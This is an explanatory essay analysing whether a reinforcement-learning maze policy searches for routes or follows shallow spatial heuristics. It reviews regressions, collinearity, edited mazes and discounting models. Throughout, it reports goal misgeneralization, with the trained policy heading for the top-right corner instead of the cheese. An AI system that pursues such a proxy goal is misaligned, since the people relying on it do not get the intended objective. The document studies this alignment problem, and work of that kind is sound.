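# The evidence for shallow spatial heuristics in the cheese-seeking maze policy

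## The maze policy and the question about search

The maze policy is a neural network of about 3.5 million parameters that moves a cartoon mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct moves. During training the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When experimenters later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed up and to the right instead. This is a small case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues something other than the intended goal in new situations.

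Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then examined the internals of the same network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, and most of the evidence about it dates from that year. People have since disagreed about whether this evidence shows that the network represents a target internally and works out a route to it, or that it follows much shallower rules about where things lie in the image.

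### The maze and the training

The maze is one of sixteen game-like environments in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A generator builds a new maze from each seed using Kruskal's algorithm, which opens a wall only where that joins two unconnected regions. The maze has no loops, so there is exactly one path between any two squares that does not double back, and it is the shortest. Sizes run from 3×3 to 25×25, and the program pads smaller mazes with wall to fill the 25×25 grid, so the position of the maze's top-right corner in the image varies.

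The mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. At every step the network receives the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image, so each grid square is about two and a half pixels wide. Because nothing is out of view, a policy doesn't need to remember what it saw earlier. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) makes this point about the same environment and also gives the limit of 500 steps per episode.

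Langosco and colleagues trained each network with proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio further outside that range doesn't improve the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives the derivation. A discount factor of 0.999 per step made later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

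There were fifteen of these networks, numbered from n=1 to n=15. For network n, the cheese lay on a random open square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n=5 network, and "the maze policy" means that network unless another is named.

With n=1 the cheese is always on the top-right corner square, so a policy can collect every reward by going to the corner without responding to cheese at all. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour in a network trained with the cheese fixed in the corner, which at test time went to the corner and left the cheese alone. With n=5 the policy must also find the cheese among as many as 25 squares, which make up the entire maze when it is 5×5 or smaller. Training the n=5 network therefore favoured responding to the cheese itself as well as going to the top-right, where the cheese always was in larger mazes.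 Langosco and colleagues found that performance with freely placed cheese improved as the region grew, though networks still tended to go to the top-right until the region was quite large.

Some later "cheese in the corner" results concern a different maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which traces the idea of the task to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger, uses a new version with a fixed maze size and randomly placed blocks instead of corridors generated by Kruskal's algorithm. This layout can contain loops, so there may be several shortest paths to the cheese. Applying findings about route choice from one version to the other therefore requires an argument.

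### The network

The image passes through fifteen convolutional layers in three blocks of five. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, applying each filter in the same way at every position. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers laid out like the image. This grid is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. Each block begins with a convolution and a pooling step that halves the width and height of the grids. Two residual blocks follow, each a pair of convolutions whose output the network adds to the pair's input. Mini and colleagues made most of their interventions midway through the layers, after the first residual block of the second block, where there are 128 channels of 16×16, or 32,768 activations.

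After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list and passes it through a linear layer, where every number in the list can affect every output. The network ends in two heads. The value head estimates future reward, and PPO uses this estimate during training. The policy head gives the probability of each action, and only these probabilities control the mouse. Procgen's fifteen standard actions amount to five in the maze: up, down, left, right and stay.

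The network has no memory between steps and receives one frame at a time, so the mouse's position in the image is the only trace of what happened before. If the network searches for a route, it has to complete the search within a single forward pass (one run from image to action probabilities) and start over at the next square. Until the linear layer at the end, each convolution also passes information only between nearby positions. These constraints don't rule out search, but together they make it harder for a network of this design to learn.

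### What happens when the cheese can lie anywhere

By the end of training, a network of this kind reaches the cheese in nearly every training episode, so the behaviour described here does not come from a failure to learn the task. In the maze generated from seed 26,307, the cheese is at the bottom centre, far from anywhere it could have been during training in a maze of that size, and the policy leads the mouse to it. In the maze from seed 59,195, the cheese is at the bottom left, close to the start. But when the mouse is three squares north of the cheese, the policy sends it to the top-right corner.

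Mini and colleagues drew vector fields to show such behaviour at a glance. They placed the mouse on each open square of one maze in turn, ran the network, and drew an arrow based on the action probabilities. The horizontal part of the arrow is the probability of right minus the probability of left, and the vertical part is up minus down. If the policy gives right 0.6, left 0.1, up 0.2, down 0.05 and stay 0.05, the arrow is (0.5, 0.15), which is long and points right with a slight upward tilt. Following the arrows from the bottom left shows where the mouse will probably end up. Unlike a video of one run, the plot also covers squares the mouse would seldom visit.

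Short arrows need careful interpretation because an arrow of length zero can mean either that the policy stays put or that it gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. In both cases, the mouse makes no progress on average.

The most useful place to look in a vector field is the decision square, the junction where the path from the start to the cheese splits from the path from the start to the top-right corner. Each path is unique because the maze has no loops. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In those mazes, a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese without having to choose between the two, so counting them as evidence of cheese-seeking would overstate the policy's tendency to seek cheese.

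Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes, ran the policy once in each, and discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese inside the top-right 5×5 squares. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. This policy does not fit the common description of a network that learned to go to the corner and ignores the cheese. In some of the other runs, the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and it could settle well short of the top-right.

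### Three questions in one

The question of whether the maze policy "plans" combines three others: whether the network represents a target, how it chooses between the cheese and the top-right of the maze when they lie down different branches, and how it finds the route to the one it heads for.

Answering any one of these questions settles little about the others. A program could pick whichever of two targets is nearer in a straight line and then search exhaustively for a route to it. Its choices would look shallow in any statistical analysis, even though it finds its route by search. A robot that follows the right-hand wall would eventually reach the cheese in a loop-free maze without representing a target or comparing routes.

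In 2023, Mini and colleagues showed by regression that a few distances in the maze predict what the policy does at decision squares, which is evidence about how it chooses. They also found eleven channels midway through the network that mark the position of the cheese, which bears on whether the policy represents a target. Neither result is about how the policy gets from one square to the next, although people often cite both as if they were.

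Calling the policy's behavior "goal misgeneralization" also leaves open whether it searches. Under the formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, a policy qualifies if it earns low reward in the new setting and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules from observation to action. This definition concerns the policy's path through the maze and doesn't require examining the network. Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only for scripted trajectories in a simple gridworld, because the calculation soon becomes intractable. They also stated that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", in which a trained network itself runs an optimization process.

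### Terms that an experiment could test

A **represented target** is an internal variable that encodes a location and steers behaviour toward that location when changed. To test for one, an experimenter has to recover the location from the activations, then overwrite them to encode a different location and see whether the mouse goes there. Moving the cheese in the image is not enough, because any policy that responds to cheese would respond to that. The test is still fairly easy to pass, since a variable that only records where the cheese is would pass it, whether one calls that variable a goal or a perception.

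**Search** is a computation that generates several candidate routes or plans, evaluates them and picks one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) similarly defines an "optimizer" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. The paper warns against inferring internal search from good results. For example, a bottle cap holds water in very well, but the search that produced it happened in the designer's mind.

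For the maze policy, search would mean that the activations contain information about branches the mouse does not take, that this information changes when a wall closes one of those branches, and that editing it changes the mouse's move. A flood fill, which spreads outward from the cheese square by square, is a borderline case. It counts as search here if the network uses it to compare the open branches, but not if it only marks the corridor between the mouse and the cheese.

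Evidence of roughly this kind exists for another network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and tracks the agent's plans as they form in its activations. Some test levels add walls partway through to block the obvious route for a box, and others remove walls to open a better one. Behaviour alone would be weaker evidence, and it can also make a policy that searches look like one that doesn't. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess-playing network in which learned priors override the result of look-ahead.

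A **heuristic** is a rule that maps features of the scene to an action or preference without comparing candidate routes, such as "If the cheese is within a few squares, go toward it." If the policy uses only a heuristic on certain features, then edits to the maze that don't change those features should not change the move. Path distance, the number of legal steps between two squares, makes this test harder to apply. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance that ignores walls, depends only on the two positions, but path distance also depends on the walls between them. A policy whose choices vary with path distance must therefore process those walls somehow or rely on something that correlates with the length of the path. Which of these the network does is an empirical question that a regression on distances cannot answer.

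The last term comes from shard theory, an account of how training shapes what a system pursues, which several researchers on the 2023 work favour. A **shard** is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. In the maze, one might posit a cheese shard that is strong when the cheese is near and a separate top-right shard. Researchers can test for a shard by weakening the supposed influence and checking that behaviour changes in the contexts where it should be active and stays the same elsewhere. The definition specifies when an influence operates but not what kind of computation it is, so a shard could be a heuristic or could contain its own search.

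## Which distances predict the choice at a junction

Most of the statistics about the maze policy concern how it chooses between the cheese and the top-right. Path distance to the cheese clearly affects this choice. When the path is longer but every straight-line distance is the same, the policy is less likely to turn toward the cheese. A common summary of the statistics, that the policy goes by straight-line distance instead of path distance, is therefore wrong. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese may have its own effect, but this is the weakest of the reported findings, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated one of their tests on new mazes.

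Part of the confusion may come from another straight-line distance, between the cheese and the top-right corner, which predicts the outcome better than any path distance does.

### How the regressions work

All the analyses use logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the mouse reached the cheese. It multiplies each feature of the maze by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant called the intercept. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 mean about 0.88, and log-odds of −2 mean about 0.12. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse reaches the cheese less often when that distance is greater and the other features stay the same.

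Fitting the regression means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The researchers also used an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With this penalty, a feature that barely improves the fit gets a coefficient of exactly zero. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, about 80% of the weights in a handwritten-digit classifier end up at zero this way.

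The researchers scored each regression by its accuracy on mazes not used to fit it. They compared this with the accuracy of always guessing "cheese", which equals the fraction of mazes where the mouse reaches the cheese.

### The first analysis

The first regression appeared in a March 2023 blog post by the same team as the 2023 paper. Videos of the policy had suggested that three distances matter: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the top-right, and from the cheese to the top-right. Each distance can be measured in steps or in a straight line, and "top-right" can mean the corner square or the 5×5 region where the cheese lay in training. With one extra measure of the cheese's position, this made eleven candidate features.

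The team fitted the regression on 8,000 randomly chosen mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It then removed features one at a time and kept the four whose removal cost accuracy:

- Euclidean distance from the cheese to the top-right square: −2.786
- path distance from the decision square to the cheese: −1.084
- Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese: −0.623
- Euclidean distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region: +1.326

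With these four features the regression was right 83.3% of the time, against 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

Path distance to the cheese had a larger coefficient than straight-line distance. The post presented the straight-line effect as an addition to the path effect, and featured it prominently because Alex Turner, who led the project, had proposed looking for it before the work began. Shard theory had led Turner to expect the effect, while an account based on discounted reward gives no reason to expect it. The post concluded that the policy responds to perceptual properties such as visual closeness as well as to path distances, so a summary that leaves out path distances is mistaken.

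The positive coefficient puzzled the team. They had expected the policy to be less likely to go to the cheese from a junction far from the corner, since such a junction looks less like the situations in which the policy found cheese during training. When they used distance to the corner as the only feature, its coefficient was negative, as they had expected.

Dan Braun commented that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that even their signs can be misleading. Braun suggested plotting the correlations between the features and checking how much the coefficients change on a different dataset. Turner and Peli Grietzer, who had done the statistics, addressed these points in a follow-up post, *Behavioral Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (2023).

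### Eleven features, one at a time

For the follow-up, Peli and Alex used the 5,239 runs in which the policy had a real choice. Always guessing "cheese" gives a baseline accuracy of 71.4% on these runs. They first fitted a separate regression for each of the eleven features and averaged its accuracy over 1,000 random splits, using 80% of the runs for fitting and 20% for testing.

| Feature | Accuracy |
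|---|---|
| Euclidean, cheese to top-right 5×5 | 77.5% |
| Euclidean, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Euclidean, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Path, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
| Path, cheese to top-right 5×5 | 73.5% |
| Path, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |
| *Always guessing "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the image grid | 71.3% |
| Euclidean, decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |
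| Path, decision square to top-right square | 70.9% |
| Path, decision square to top-right 5×5 | 70.8% |
| Euclidean, decision square to top-right 5×5 | 70.8% |

All six features that beat the baseline involve the cheese, and all six have negative coefficients, so the farther away the cheese is by any of these measures, the less often the mouse gets it. The cheese's distance from the corner of its own maze helps predict the choice, but its position in the whole image does not. The two measures differ because smaller mazes have padding around them.

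In this table, straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese predicts the choice slightly better than path distance, 76.1% against 75.4%. But we can't conclude from single-feature scores that the policy uses straight-line distance rather than path distance, because mazes with a long path to the cheese are mostly the same mazes in which the cheese is far away in a straight line.

### Two distances that nearly coincide

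The correlation between the two junction-to-cheese distances is 0.886, where 1 would mean that either one determines the other exactly. When features are this strongly correlated, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with almost no loss of fit. Braun had raised this problem, known as collinearity.

The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its coefficient. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict. A correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65, which roughly doubles the coefficient's standard error. Peli and Alex report factors of 4.64 for the path distance and 4.66 for the straight-line distance, and treat anything above 4 as a warning. Straight-line distance from cheese to corner has a factor of only 1.05 alongside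 those two, so they barely affect the standard error of its coefficient.

The features overlap far more when all six successful ones are in one regression. Mini and colleagues report variance inflation factors of about 108 for the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right, which differ only in whether they end at the corner square or at the 5×5 region. Interpreting either distance's coefficient separately makes little sense in that regression.

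Peli and Alex consulted a statistician, who knew of no rigorous method that would be quick to apply. The statistician advised them to add and drop features and to distrust any whose coefficient changes sign. In the six-feature regression, which predicted the choice correctly 84.1% of the time, the coefficients were −2.522 for the Euclidean distance from cheese to corner, −1.200 for the path distance from junction to cheese, and −0.523 for the Euclidean distance from junction to cheese. These three coefficients were also negative when each feature was used alone. The other three turned positive or fell to almost zero.

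A regression on only the three stable features predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Its coefficients were −1.405 for the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, −0.577 for the path distance from junction to cheese, and −0.516 for the straight-line distance from junction to cheese, with an intercept of 1.355. It made over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". No regression could reliably avoid some of the remaining errors, because the mouse samples its moves at random and each maze was run only once.

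The two write-ups differ slightly on whether the coefficients keep the same sign. Peli and Alex repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features and found that the junction-to-cheese coefficients never changed sign, but the cheese-to-corner coefficient changed a few times. Mini and colleagues report no sign changes for any of the three. The paper also lists the straight-line junction-to-cheese coefficient in the six-feature regression as +0.523, where the post has −0.523. The paper almost certainly omits a minus sign, because every other number in the two lists is identical and the paper's text includes this feature among those that never changed sign.

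### From coefficients to probabilities

The published coefficients come without units, but they can't be per grid square. If they were, the log-odds with all three distances at 10 squares would be about −23.6, and the mouse would practically never reach the cheese. The coefficients are plausible if each distance is standardized, meaning that it is measured in standard deviations from its average across these mazes. If the distances are also roughly normally distributed, the coefficients imply that the mouse reaches the cheese about 71% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

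On that reading, the three-feature regression is

log-odds = 1.355 − 1.405C − 0.577P − 0.516E

where C is the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, P the path distance from junction to cheese, and E the straight-line distance from junction to cheese. In a maze where all three are average, the log-odds are 1.355 and the probability of reaching the cheese is 0.79. Making the path one standard deviation longer lowers this to 0.69. If the straight-line distance to the cheese is also one standard deviation greater, the probability is 0.57.

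Distance from the corner has a bigger effect. With the other two distances at their averages, moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.49, and moving it one standard deviation closer raises the probability to 0.94.

These figures are the regression's predictions, and the split between P and E is much less certain than their combined effect. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression for this network on a smaller sample of about 550 mazes. There the path coefficient was −0.348 and the straight-line coefficient was −0.745, so straight-line distance appears to matter about twice as much as path distance. In the larger sample, the path coefficient was slightly larger in magnitude than the straight-line coefficient, but the two added up to −1.093 in both samples.

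### A fourth influence that the sign test may have hidden

Peli and Alex dismissed the features that changed sign as statistical artifacts with no intuitive mechanism behind them, which may have been too hasty. A feature can have one sign by itself and the opposite sign once other features are in the regression. Both signs can be correct, because the first describes the feature's overall relationship with the choice and the second describes that relationship with the other features held fixed.

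In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the top-right square always passes through the decision square. The length of that path is therefore the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese plus the number from the decision square to the top-right square. If a regression already includes the first number, adding the path length can only contribute information about the second.

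When Peli and Alex added the distance to the corner to their three stable features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, matching the accuracy with all six features. The coefficient of the added feature was +1.099. It should be positive if a distant corner competes less strongly with the cheese. A reader of the March post suggested the same explanation for the positive coefficient that had puzzled the team. Discounting future reward would also produce a positive coefficient.

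Adding the straight-line distance from the junction to the top-right 5×5 region raised accuracy slightly, to 84.5%. The new feature's coefficient was +1.239, and the coefficient on the path from cheese to corner fell from 1.099 to 0.038, as expected if both features stand in for the distance between junction and corner.

However, the positive coefficient could reflect geometry rather than a weaker pull from a distant corner. If the cheese stays at fixed straight-line distances from the junction and the corner, it lies closer to the line between them when they are farther apart. Going to the cheese would then often mean going up and to the right, toward the corner, anyway.

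Whichever explanation is right, this feature improves accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese improves it by 0.7 percentage points.

### How well the straight-line effect holds up

That figure of 0.7 comes from dropping each stable feature from the three-feature regression in turn:

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
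| Without Euclidean, cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without path, junction to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without Euclidean, junction to cheese | 81.7% |

Removing the distance from cheese to corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. Removing either the path distance or the straight-line distance from junction to cheese lowers it very little, because the other distance mostly compensates. Peli and Alex counted the similar losses as evidence for the straight-line effect, because they were already confident about path distance and removing straight-line distance lowered accuracy just as much. But their confidence about path distance came largely from experiments on edited mazes, so a similar loss of accuracy doesn't justify the same confidence about straight-line distance.

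The loss is also small in absolute terms, since 0.7 points is about 37 of the 5,239 mazes in the sample. Averaging over many random splits reduces the effect of chance in which mazes land in the test set, but it doesn't add new mazes to the sample.

On a second, independent batch of 10,000 runs in new mazes, Peli and Alex found that dropping the straight-line distance between junction and cheese did not reduce the regression's accuracy. Their other qualitative results replicated, including the ranking of the features and the pattern of sign changes. They call the failure to replicate the loss of accuracy their biggest source of doubt about the effect. The effect could still be real, since accuracy is a coarse measure. If a feature moves a prediction from 0.9 to 0.6, the regression still predicts "cheese" and its accuracy doesn't change. But an effect that appears in only one of two samples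 of this size is either small or hard to separate from path distance.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three features to thirteen of the fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the n=1 and n=2 networks, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

| n | Euclidean, cheese to corner | Euclidean, junction to cheese | Path, junction to cheese |
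|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | 0.000 | −0.681 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.476 | −0.276 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.745 | −0.348 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −0.324 | −1.606 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −0.208 | −1.087 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.606 | −0.759 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.112 | −0.933 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −0.040 | −1.051 |
| 11 | −1.212 | 0.000 | −1.102 |
| 12 | −1.732 | 0.000 | −0.860 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −0.045 | −1.002 |
| 14 | −1.394 | +0.150 | −0.743 |
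| 15 | −1.726 | −0.402 | −0.663 |

The path coefficient and the coefficient on the distance from cheese to corner are negative for all thirteen networks. The coefficient on the straight-line distance from junction to cheese is zero for three networks, close to zero for n=9, 10 and 13, and positive for n=14. It is larger in magnitude than the path coefficient only for n=4 and n=5. The network that everyone studied has the largest straight-line coefficient.

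When two features overlap heavily, an L1 penalty often keeps one and discards the other. A zero coefficient therefore means that the straight-line distance added too little to outweigh the penalty, which doesn't prove that the network ignores that distance. The individual numbers are also noisy, with only 550 mazes per network. But if noise alone decided which of the two distances the penalty discards, it would probably discard the path distance at least occasionally, and it never does.

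Peli and Alex report weak but suggestive evidence for the straight-line effect, and strong evidence for the effects of path distance and distance from cheese to corner. Turner says in a footnote that he would no longer have made the straight-line effect a headline result of the March post. The later paper by Mini and colleagues is less consistent. In the main text, they state that straight-line distance predicts behaviour even after controlling for path distance, and infer that visual proximity to cheese activates the policy's pursuit of it. They are more cautious about straight-line distance in the appendix, where they report that their conclusions held on a second dataset but don't mention that the straight-line effect had faltered on it. The appendix and the follow-up post are more reliable on this effect than the paper's main text.

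A commenter on the post by Peli and Alex Turner objected more broadly that these distances can matter only when the network is far from certain to reach the cheese, which is a narrow and rather artificial condition for a maze-solver. The commenter predicted that slightly more varied training, such as putting some cheese in the bottom-right, would produce a network that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner doubted that many of the possible slight changes would do this, since even the n=15 network sometimes goes to the top-right, but he thought that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares might well work. The coefficients for n=15 show that distances still help to separate that network's successes from its failures, but not that they matter much in practice for a network that rarely fails.

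### Lengthening the path by hand

These regressions would give path distance a negative coefficient even if the policy ignored it at the junction. The outcome is whether the mouse reached the cheese in a run with randomly drawn moves, and a longer path gives it more chances to go astray after it has turned the right way. If the mouse had a 2% chance of wandering off for good at every step toward the cheese, it would complete a 10-step path 82% of the time and a 40-step path only 45% of the time.

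Peli and Alex saw this problem and ran a different experiment to avoid it. They edited large mazes by hand to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese without moving the cheese, the junction or the corner. They then measured the probability of the first move toward the cheese at the decision square, which doesn't depend on what happens to the mouse later. Lengthening the route reliably lowered that probability.

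Mini and colleagues show one such pair of mazes as vector fields. In the maze with the short route, the arrows at the junction lead to the cheese. In the maze with the long, winding route, the policy is far less likely to go to the cheese, although the straight-line distance is the same.

This is the clearest evidence against the common summary. A policy that chose only by straight-line distances would behave identically in both mazes, because none of those distances differ. However, neither write-up gives the number of edited mazes or an average effect size, and Peli and Alex call their experience with such edits extensive but not rigorous. Besides lengthening the route, a detour adds bends and may change the direction in which the corridor leaves the junction. The edits therefore show that the policy responds to the walls between the junction and the cheese, in the direction expected if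 it used path length, but not that it computes path length.

The matching experiment for straight-line distance is harder to build because it requires moving the cheese or the junction without changing the path length or the distance from the cheese to the corner. Peli and Alex made only a few such edits, with mixed results that they found suggestive but hard to interpret.

They also suspected that the straight-line effect would be clearer in a regression that predicts the policy's action probabilities around the decision square instead of whether the mouse eventually gets the cheese. This would test both distances more fairly because it would remove the built-in penalty on long paths and much of the randomness of single runs. They did not run this regression for the follow-up because collecting the necessary statistics would have taken substantial extra work.

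## Whether discounted path costs could explain the choices

The edited mazes provide evidence that path length influences the choice at the junction. Path length is also the only distance that should matter to an agent that discounts future reward. Mini and colleagues note that an optimal policy would generally depend only on the number of steps. This raises the question of how much of the maze policy's behaviour an ordinary discounting agent would reproduce.

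### A discounting agent at the junction

Suppose an agent gives the cheese a fixed value V_cheese and the top-right corner a fixed value V_corner. It multiplies each value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step on the way there. As before, P is the path distance from the junction to the cheese, and let Q be the path distance from the junction to the corner. The agent takes the cheese when

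γ^P · V_cheese > γ^Q · V_corner

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

P − Q < ln(V_cheese / V_corner) / ln(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so the agent goes to the cheese unless the cheese is more than a fixed number of steps farther away than the corner.

V_corner doesn't come from the training reward, which the mouse earned only at the cheese. An agent that optimised that reward would have V_corner = 0 and would choose the path to the cheese at every junction. The rival account includes a value for the corner because the policy often goes there, and discounting would then have to explain the rest of the policy's choices.

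With γ = 0.95, V_cheese = 10 and V_corner = 8, a discounting agent goes to the cheese unless the path there is more than 4.35 steps longer than the path to the corner. Two mazes can both put the cheese 10 steps from the junction and the corner 14, yet differ in the straight-line distance to the cheese. In one, the corridor doubles back, so the cheese is 2 squares from the junction, behind a wall. In the other, the corridor is straight and the cheese is 10 squares away. The agent takes the cheese in both, because the cheese is worth 10 × 0.95^10 = 5.99 and the corner 8 × 0.95^14 = 3.90. If the corridor grows to 20 steps, the cheese is worth only 3.58 and the agent goes to the corner, whatever the straight-line distance. Peli and Alex saw a shift in the same direction when they lengthened corridors by hand.

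Discounting in training was much weaker, at 0.999 per step. At that rate, 30 extra steps reduce the value by only about 3%. If the corner is 14 steps away, lengthening the path to the cheese from 10 steps to 40 changes the agent's choice only if V_cheese and V_corner are within about 3% of each other. The account therefore works only if the two values are nearly tied or the discounting is steeper than the training setup supplied. Steeper discounting isn't absurd, since a policy that sometimes wanders off becomes less likely to arrive with every extra step.

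### The coefficients that looked like artifacts

Discounting also makes a prediction about two positive coefficients that Peli and Alex declined to interpret. The path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the junction, so its length is P + Q. If P is fixed, a longer path means that the corner is farther from the junction. A more distant corner is worth less, so a longer path should favour the cheese.

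In the numerical example, the agent prefers a corner 14 steps away to cheese 20 steps away. If the corner is 16 steps away instead, its value drops from 3.90 to 3.52, just below the cheese's 3.58, and the agent switches to the cheese. This change lengthens the path from cheese to corner from 34 steps to 36.

Both coefficients have the predicted sign. They are +1.099 for the number of steps from cheese to corner and +1.326 for the junction's straight-line distance to the top-right 5×5 region, a rough stand-in for Q. Neither write-up connects these numbers with discounting, so the connection is an inference from their results.

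A reader of the March post by Mini and colleagues had already made half of the discounting argument by suggesting that a distant corner competes less with the cheese. That reader did not write down a discounting rule, and the coefficient of +1.099 appeared only in the follow-up post the next month. Vivek Hebbar asked about a different coefficient, the large one on the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, which seemed odd for a network whose convolutions apply the same filters everywhere. Another commenter guessed that the regression was approximating some nonlinear relationship, then withdrew the guess for that distance but kept it for the junction's distance to the 5×5 region.

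The sign alone is weak support, because the geometry of the mazes could also produce it. A sharper check is possible. Suppose the agent chooses with some randomness, so that its odds of taking the cheese are a power of the ratio between the two discounted values. Then

log-odds = constant − κP + κQ

where κ is a positive number that depends on the discount and on how random the choice is. The regression used P and the total path P + Q instead of P and Q. In those terms the equation becomes

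log-odds = constant − 2κP + κ(P + Q)

So, per step, the coefficient on the path to the cheese should be negative and exactly twice the size of the coefficient on the total path. The published coefficients are −1.211 and +1.099, respectively. These are probably per standard deviation, in which case they fit the two-to-one ratio only if the total path varies about 1.8 times as much between mazes as the path to the cheese does. That is plausible, but neither write-up gives the standard deviations needed to check it.

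Another of the March results fits discounting less well. The junction's distance to the top-right region had a negative coefficient when it was the only feature. Pure discounting could produce this only if each extra step to the corner came, on average, with more than one extra step to the cheese. A simpler explanation is that in mazes where the junction is far from the corner, the cheese tends to be too, and that the cheese's distance from the corner matters for some reason other than path length.

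### What fixed values and path lengths cannot produce

The regression that yielded +1.099 tests that suspicion well. It includes both P and P + Q, which together determine Q, so it holds constant everything that the discounting agent takes into account. If the agent described the policy well, the straight-line distances should have explained little more. But adding the total path to the regression increased the effect of the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, changing its coefficient from −1.405 to −2.181.

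This is the best supported of the straight-line effects. In addition to the regression evidence, Peli and Alex changed this distance by hand in edited mazes, again without a rigorous protocol, and looked at the first move from the junction. The policy went for the cheese less often when the cheese was farther from the corner.

A pair of mazes in the March post supports the same point without statistics. In one, the mouse goes four squares off its route to the top-right corner to reach the cheese. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't go two squares off its route. A discounting agent with fixed values could behave like this only if the corner were more than two steps nearer to the junction in the second maze, and the corner is very probably farther away there. The researchers picked these mazes as an illustration, so the pair doesn't show how often this happens.

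The straight-line distance from junction to cheese is the other effect that simple discounting can't produce. Its coefficient barely changes when the total path is added to the regression, from −0.516 to −0.515. However, this effect held up less well on new mazes, and the case against simple discounting is much stronger when it doesn't rely on this effect. Peli and Alex conclude that straight-line effects seem to rule out a model with a fixed value for cheese, a fixed value for the corner and a time discount. The effect of the distance from cheese to corner is enough to support that conclusion.

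### Shards or a better utility function

Peli and Alex think that the policy is easier to describe as a coalition of shards, in which several heuristic parts of the network favor different moves and their influence varies with the situation. In the training mazes, the junction almost always lay inside the 5×5 region, so whenever the network earned reward for a move clearly toward the cheese and not just toward the corner, the cheese was close to both the mouse and the top-right. They suggest that each kind of closeness then became a separate influence, which fades gradually in test mazes less like the training ones. This would explain why the distance from cheese to corner matters, which discounting doesn't explain.

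They give two reasons for preferring this description to a utility function, which assigns each outcome a fixed value for the agent to maximise. First, they weakly suspect that the policy's priorities change as the mouse moves through a single maze. Second, even if the priorities are stable, they expect the matching utility function to be a contrived mixture of maze properties, and a list of shards and their triggers to be shorter. They don't claim that any reasonable utility function could describe the policy perfectly, and the dispute is over which approximation is best.

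One proposed utility function might explain the policy's choices. On every turn, the agent receives a value that increases as it gets closer to the top-right, plus a constant if it is on the same square as the cheese. The proposal also assumes that the agent discounts future value and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

The following numbers illustrate how this could reproduce the data. Let the value per turn be 1/(1 + r), where r is the straight-line distance to the corner, and let the cheese add 0.9 per turn. Sitting in the corner then yields 1 per turn, compared with 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 for sitting on cheese 4 squares from the corner and 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 for cheese 19 squares away. So this agent goes for cheese near the corner and ignores cheese far from it, and discounting makes it care about path length too. The false belief matters because an agent that expected the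 episode to end at the cheese would not expect any value from later turns. Peli and Alex doubted that a function like this would match the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

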